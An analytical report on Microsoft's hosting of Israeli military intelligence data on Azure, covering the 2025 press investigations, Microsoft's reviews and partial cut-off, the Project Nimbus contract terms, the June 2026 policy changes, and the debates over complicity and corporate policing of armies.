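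Microsoft's review was probably closer to the weaker kind. An employee may know that a ministry buys translation without knowing what an analyst does with a translated call. The analyst may copy a name into a target list on the army's own servers, and the decision to strike is made there or later, where Microsoft can't see it. Microsoft said in its defence that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for surveillance and operations, and that it had supplied IMOD with no such software. If so, Microsoft did not build a targeting program, but its review also could not examine the step most likely to reveal harm.

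### The August 2025 investigation

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific account. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a customised and segregated area within Azure. The unit then moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there. Until then, its own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects.

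The leaked documents mostly concern the business relationship and its scale. They suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. One describes daily contact between Microsoft and the unit. In documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data. The summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians, and the passages +972 Magazine quotes from the documents do not mention phone calls.

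The journalists relied on unnamed sources for how the recordings were used. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used them to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Others described their use in the West Bank. One officer said the army searched the recordings for an excuse when it lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone there. Several sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Another said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the files were, because the unit had told them its servers were full and it needed space for audio.

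The article's most serious claim, about air strikes, comes from anonymous sources. Outsiders cannot verify it, and the article cites no document to support it. However, three people made the claim, and they were describing their own side's operations.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never been aware of its services being used to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It also said it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with civilian companies were legally supervised and that it acted in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process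 data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services.

More evidence about the contents emerged in October 2026 from an American prosecution. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls made by a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. In a document in the court file, a Shin Bet representative said the originals had been inaccessible since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. If the report is accurate, an Israeli agency has confirmed in writing that at least some intercepted calls were on Microsoft's cloud, although a few calls by one suspect do not show that the collection was indiscriminate.

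### What 11,500 terabytes can prove

The storage figure, 11,500 terabytes, is the most concrete number in the August report, and Microsoft could confirm or refute it from its own records without opening a file. The figure is less informative about what the files contain. A terabyte is a trillion bytes and a byte is eight bits, so the total is 9.2 × 10¹⁶ bits. A standard digital phone line carries 64,000 bits of sound a second, so that much storage would hold about 1.44 × 10¹² seconds, or 400 million hours, of audio at that rate.

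The Guardian's own equivalent was roughly 200 million hours, which implies 128,000 bits a second. That rate would fit recordings that keep each speaker on a separate 64,000-bit track, but it is also a common setting for ordinary audio files, and the journalists may simply have used it for a rough conversion. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| What the files might be | Bits per second | Hours in 11,500 terabytes |
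|---|---|---|
| Audio at the rate the Guardian's figure implies | 128,000 | 200 million |
| Calls at the standard phone-line rate | 64,000 | 400 million |
| Calls compressed as on a mobile network | 12,200 | 2.1 billion |
| Video of moderate quality | 5,000,000 | 5.1 million |

The total proves little by itself, as the video row shows. About 170 cameras running continuously for three and a half years would use the same amount of storage, and an army might easily have that many drones and checkpoints.

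The figure also does not quite confirm that the project met its reported goal of storing "a million calls an hour". If calls average three minutes, 200 million hours is four billion calls, which the unit would have collected in less than six months at that rate. The unit may have fallen short of the goal, deleted older calls or compressed them heavily, or sources may have been describing a peak rate.

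It is also unclear whose data this is. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and +972 Magazine cautioned that it was impossible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. In September, Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gave a lower figure for the data held in the Netherlands: up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the Guardian's implied rate. Some retellings left out +972's caution. Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that more than 200 million hours of phone calls had been captured, treating a conversion from storage size to hours as a count of recordings.

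A storage record can show that a customer keeps far more data than office work requires, where it keeps the data and how fast the amount is growing. The record is much more informative when combined with records of AI use. Azure generally charges for transcription by the hour of audio and for translation by the character, so a bill for millions of hours of Arabic transcription would reveal a good deal about what was in the store.

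### The Covington review and the cut-off

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a second review, saying the Guardian's report had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, and a consulting firm provided technical help. The review used only Microsoft's business records, and nobody involved opened IMOD's content.

Six weeks later, on 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included information about IMOD's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. He did not list the other elements or mention air strikes. Microsoft had told IMOD that it was disabling specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services.

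Smith referred only to "a unit" within the ministry, and Microsoft would not tell the AP whether it was Unit 8200. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified it as Unit 8200, citing sources familiar with the situation who said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the terms of service by storing surveillance data in Azure. Smith was more careful in public. SecurityWeek reported that he said the review had found use that violated the terms, but in his message to staff he wrote only that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's story and that Microsoft was acting to ensure compliance. Under the contract, a reasonable belief that the terms had been violated was enough for Microsoft to act, at least for the AI services.

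Microsoft kept the wider contract with the ministry in place and continued its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. A partial cut-off was to be expected under the Acceptable Use Policy, in which Microsoft promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary. But the policy does not require Microsoft to keep selling to a customer indefinitely, so Microsoft chose to continue the rest of the relationship.

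Covington finished its work after the September announcement. In June 2026, Microsoft reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed and outlined new internal rules. Microsoft had given IMOD a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but did not disclose what, if anything, the ministry offered. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the contents of the data and its operational use remained unknown because nobody had examined it.

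The second review casts doubt on the first. In May Microsoft had found no breach, but by September it had found enough evidence in its own business records to act. The AP had reported Unit 8200's subscriptions and the use of Azure for mass surveillance three months before the first review ended. Smith partly explained the change when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not reach because of its privacy commitments. A large storage bill is also much stronger evidence once someone has reported what is being stored. But that does not explain why the first reviewers missed or discounted the internal emails and documents, unless they were looking for direct evidence of harm in Gaza and paid little attention to surveillance.

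The employees who knew most may also not have told headquarters. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The Guardian reported that the inquiry also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. Interviews and internal records are good evidence only if the staff who deal with the customer are candid in them, and a security clearance may bar those staff from disclosing some of what they know.

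### The grounds for the decision

Smith based the review on two principles, both derived from privacy: Microsoft does not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians, and it respects its customers' privacy. These principles conflict when the customer is conducting the surveillance. Microsoft handled the conflict by acting on other evidence without opening the customer's files, which protects customers but means that enforcement may depend on a leak. Smith also cited the terms of service and reminded employees that Microsoft is not a government and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

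Microsoft appealed to its own human rights commitments in May 2025, and in June 2026 it cited the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It did not invoke international humanitarian law in any of its statements on the case over that period. The claim that the Israeli military's conduct complied with international law came from the military itself.

Privacy was probably an easier ground for Microsoft to act on than humanitarian law, which lets armies gather intelligence in war and has no general ban on intercepting an enemy population's calls. Humanitarian law does restrict whom armies may use that intelligence to attack and how much civilian harm they may accept. But to judge a strike, Microsoft would have needed to know the target, the expected casualties and what the commander knew at the time, and it would not have found these in billing records and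 emails about storage.

Basing the decision on the principle against mass surveillance also limits what it covers. An army that stored only the calls of genuine suspects, and then used them to plan unlawful strikes, would not have breached that principle. If it had used AI services, it would have breached the AI code's clause against harming individuals, but Microsoft does not seem to apply that clause literally to armed forces. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, asks whether Microsoft objected to hosting the surveillance programme or to the programme itself. If it objected to the programme, Berger writes, the company might also have to worry about an intelligence unit's use of Word, Excel or Windows.

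## What the cut-off changed, and the dispute over whether it was enough

Most of the recordings had probably left the Netherlands before Microsoft disabled part of the Israeli defence ministry's service on 25 September 2025. Sources told the Guardian that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands had held up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls for Unit 8200. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* (2025), the data appeared to have left the country within days of the Guardian's August investigation, about six weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered CBS's questions about a transfer.

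### What the military lost

Berger notes that several Israeli outlets quoted unnamed military officials who said the unit had expected the decision, backed up its data and suffered no damage to its operational capabilities. The speed of the data transfer makes some preparation plausible. Sending 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a steady 106 gigabits a second, which large data centres can handle but an army would struggle to arrange at short notice.

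The Shin Bet, however, said in the American prosecution over the 7 October attack that Microsoft's block had made some original recordings inaccessible. The military had reason to play down the damage, while the Shin Bet had to explain missing evidence. Their accounts could both be true if the unit saved most but not all of its recordings, or moved some out of the Netherlands but kept them on Azure.

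The unit also lost access to Azure's large-scale processing and AI analysis, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025). The newspaper thought changing providers would take time and might temporarily slow the analysis behind strikes in Gaza, but would probably not paralyse intelligence-gathering. That seems a fair guess, though nobody has published figures to test it.

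A supplier's leverage depends on how quickly the customer can replace it. Unit 8200 had several weeks' warning and could move to rival clouds, so Microsoft could withdraw from the programme but not stop it. Microsoft will also have less to withhold in a future dispute. IMOD kept its other Microsoft services, but The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported in May 2026 that defence IT units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software, over which Microsoft has little control.

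### The Nimbus terms

Amazon may have no right to do what Microsoft did. In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to Israeli government agencies, including the military, for at least seven years. *Google & Amazon agreed to 'stringent & unorthodox controls' in Project Nimbus* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, which state that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israel may use any service that its own law permits, as long as it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology.

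The documents also describe a way around secret court orders. If a foreign court makes a company hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a payment based on the telephone code of the court's country. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If that payment would break the order, the company pays 100,000 shekels instead, which reveals that it disclosed data but not to which country.

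Google and Amazon both deny evading legal orders. Google says its acceptable use policy governs the contract, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon says it cannot see what customers run on its cloud. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished +972 Magazine's version of the investigation, reported that the two companies beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these terms. Microsoft sells to the Israeli government and military under separate contracts, so it could still enforce its own terms.

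If the recordings did go to Amazon, the Palestinians on them gained little, because the surveillance would have moved from a supplier that could refuse the work to one that had reportedly given up that right. Similar pressure is now building on Google. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that investors managing $1.15 trillion had asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI.

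### Trouble at the Israeli subsidiary

Alon Haimovich stepped down in May 2026 after four years as head of Microsoft Israel. The Decoder, again citing Globes, reported that his departure followed the company's investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about IMOD. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the business. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* (2026) linked his departure to breaches of Microsoft's code of ethics in dealings with Israeli security bodies, but did not say who had committed them.

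Ynet also reported that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it. This is unsurprising in a country with conscription, and such experience helps in selling to an army. But it meant that headquarters' knowledge of the unit depended on people who might be called up to serve in it. The following month, Microsoft published a summary of its investigation that did not mention the departures.

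### The five steps of June 2026

In that summary, Microsoft announced five changes. It is revising the review it conducts before signing national security contracts. Microsoft says it had no information about what Unit 8200 meant to store, so a stricter review might have caught the project at the start. Microsoft has not said which deals count as national security work, which customer answers would stop a sale, or whether renewals such as IMOD's will go through the new process.

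A review at signing cannot detect later changes in how a customer uses Microsoft's services, such as Israel's after October 2023. Microsoft promises periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply when a project or a political situation changes. Ynet described these as checks that customers comply, which is more than Microsoft promised. The company gave no timetable and did not commit to examining military customers' usage records. That omission is surprising because the Covington review had found its evidence in Microsoft's own business records.

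Microsoft will also review how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments. This addresses the risk that the staff who know most about a project cannot legally tell headquarters about it. But Microsoft also promises to obey every country's clearance laws, so clearer guidance will not free these employees from their duty of secrecy. Microsoft could insist that the customer grant clearance to a compliance officer from outside the sales team, or it could turn down work that it cannot supervise. It has not announced either step or named the countries involved.

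The remaining steps apply to employees in general. Microsoft will give them more guidance on acceptable use, which might help a salesperson recognize a request to store a population's phone calls as a warning sign. It has not published a definition of mass surveillance for them or for customers. It has also opened a reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, where staff can anonymously raise concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology. In 2025 the decisive information had reached headquarters through a newspaper. Microsoft has not said who decides on a report, whether that person can halt a contract, or whether it will publish the number of reports and their outcomes. Employees had also been protesting openly since 2024, so the lack of a channel was only part of the problem.

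Microsoft disclosed even less about the facts. Investors say in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the company had promised to share the review's factual findings. The June summary contains no facts about what the unit did beyond those Microsoft gave in September 2025. The investors also complain that Microsoft did not explain its method, which is slightly unfair because the company did say that the reviewers used only its business data. But they are right that Microsoft did not say whether anyone had used the stored calls to choose targets. Lawyers directed the review, and Microsoft may have feared that publishing more would weaken its claim to keep the rest confidential.

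Microsoft also left out two things it had said in May 2025. Its newer statement gives mass surveillance as the only example of a forbidden use and no longer mentions the ban on harming people, which is the rule most relevant to air strikes. It also doesn't repeat that Microsoft had found no evidence of harm. The newer statement is clearer about what happened on Azure, and its summary of forbidden uses does not change the contract.

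### Employees, rights groups and shareholders

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, wants Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military. In August 2025 protesters camped at the company's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four workers, saying they had seriously breached its policies and that the protests had raised safety concerns. A year later, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the organisers were still making the same demand.

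Investor Advocates for Social Justice considers the dismissals retaliatory and fears that they will deter employees from reporting harm internally. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft sought the FBI's help in tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". An employer can discipline people for occupying an office without punishing their opinions, but screening emails for such words is harder to reconcile with promising a confidential channel, because employees considering using it will want to know who else can read their reports.

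Rights groups have given Microsoft more credit. On 7 May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined Amnesty International, Access Now, Fight for the Future and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh in a letter asking the company to publish its findings, suspend business tied to serious abuses and put safeguards in place. After news of Haimovich's departure, EFF praised Microsoft for acting on its own standards and urged Google and Amazon to do the same, but objected that outsiders still had to guess why he had left. The June summary only partly met the demand for findings, and Microsoft continued to supply IMOD with cloud and AI services.

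Shareholders have made a more modest request, for a report on whether Microsoft's human rights due diligence works, including whether military customers misuse its technology. The proposal failed at the annual meeting in December 2025 but won over 26 percent of the vote. It has been filed again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, backed by holders of more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million. Those holdings are a tiny fraction of Microsoft, so the 26 percent vote is a better measure of investors' concern. Microsoft replies in general terms that it already assesses human rights risks continuously, uses outside experts for formal assessments and reports on them every year, but this does not explain why the first review missed what the second one found.

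### Whether Microsoft was complicit

A coalition of legal groups wrote to Microsoft in December 2025 and again on 7 December 2026, as announced in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The groups say there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that Microsoft's Israeli contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They want the company to publish a full report, have independent investigators examine all its Israeli government contracts, and end any service that may contribute to violations. Israel denies committing these crimes. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza.

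Contribution is the easier part of the charge to argue. Help can have a substantial effect on a crime without being indispensable, so the unit's ability to use another cloud does not by itself clear Microsoft. One source told the Guardian that officers planning a strike on a person in a crowded area would examine calls made by people nearby. Those calls could help them find the target or warn them that civilians were present. To prove that Microsoft assisted a crime, a prosecutor would need to tie the stored calls to a particular unlawful strike, and nobody has done so publicly.

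Microsoft's knowledge is harder to prove for the years before 2025. The company says it did not know what the unit was storing, and no published document shows an executive learning of a specific crime. A plea of ignorance is less plausible for the period after the Associated Press report of February 2025, and much less plausible after the Guardian's report in August. But Microsoft disabled the services it had linked to the Guardian's report within about seven weeks, which is evidence against willing complicity.

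The services Microsoft still sells to IMOD now matter more. In June 2026 the company confirmed that it was still supplying AI translation, which could contribute to killing more directly than a Windows licence could. If a unit used that service on intercepted calls while planning unlawful strikes, an executive who had read the legal groups' letters would already have been warned of the possibility. The letters do not prove that this is happening, and even a well-informed executive might not have acted with the purpose that the Rome Statute's stricter test requires.

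On the public evidence, the criminal case looks weak. The case under the UN Guiding Principles is stronger, because they do not require proof of a crime. Microsoft provided a customised area for the unit and was reportedly in daily contact with it, which goes beyond selling standard storage. If that amounts to contributing to a violation of privacy, the company should help provide a remedy to the people whose calls the unit kept. Microsoft has not offered a remedy or explained why it does not owe one.

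### The permit app

On 7 December 2026, The Rights Forum, a Dutch group, and the campaign organisation Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app. Their complaint may force more disclosure than the other challenges because it relies on binding law. Palestinians must use the app to request permits to travel for work, medical care or family visits, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* (2026). Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with location tracking on. A whistleblower inside Microsoft supplied technical records, and Amnesty International's Security Lab confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch servers.

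The complainants say the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they do not claim to have shown that anyone uses them that way, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), a Bosnian version of an Anadolu news agency report. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complied fully with national privacy rules. Ireland's regulator is already waiting for Microsoft's answers about a similar complaint that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed in December 2025.

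EU data protection law covers processing by a company's European operations even when the people concerned live elsewhere. Microsoft will probably argue that it is only a processor, a company that handles data on a customer's instructions, and that IMOD decides what to collect. A processor has fewer duties, but it must secure the data and warn the customer if it thinks an instruction breaks EU law. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) mentions fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, but the maximum for breaching most processor duties is 2 percent. The regulator can also demand information and order the processing to stop, however Microsoft interprets its own terms.

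### The case against companies policing armies

Some object that Microsoft has done too much. Israel has elected leaders and courts that can restrain its army, and nobody elected Smith to do so. Microsoft acted without seeing the recordings, while the army was fighting a war, and several of the Guardian's own sources said the programme had prevented attacks on Israelis. If the Shin Bet's account is right, its difficulty with the 7 October recordings is a consequence that few critics of the surveillance would have wanted. The cut-off is also hard to reconcile with Nadella's 2019 promise not to withhold technology from democracies' elected institutions.

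Berger takes the objection seriously, although he thinks companies should refuse to support abusive surveillance. He also thinks they owe it to the public not to end lawful, justified programmes, and must be extremely cautious about cutting off an agency that keeps sensitive data on their servers. If cut-offs happen often, security agencies will stop relying on these companies, especially foreign ones. Israel Hayom drew that lesson immediately, linking the decision to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's call for Israel to become self-sufficient in security industries. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions.

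He answers the objection by arguing that the usual checks are weak here. Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more intelligence after failing to foresee the 7 October attack, courts in many democracies defer to governments on security, and the Palestinians under surveillance cannot vote the government out. He adds that Microsoft could hardly claim to stay out of such judgments, since it had already chosen to stop new sales in Russia.

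Microsoft withdrew its own service from a customer that had accepted its terms; it did not order Israel to end the surveillance. A state that wants guaranteed service can run its own servers or, as Israel reportedly did with Nimbus, negotiate a contract that rules out suspension. The objection is stronger on the question of warning, because the terms were vague about surveillance. A ministry planning its defences could fairly ask to know in advance which uses would lead Microsoft to withdraw the service.
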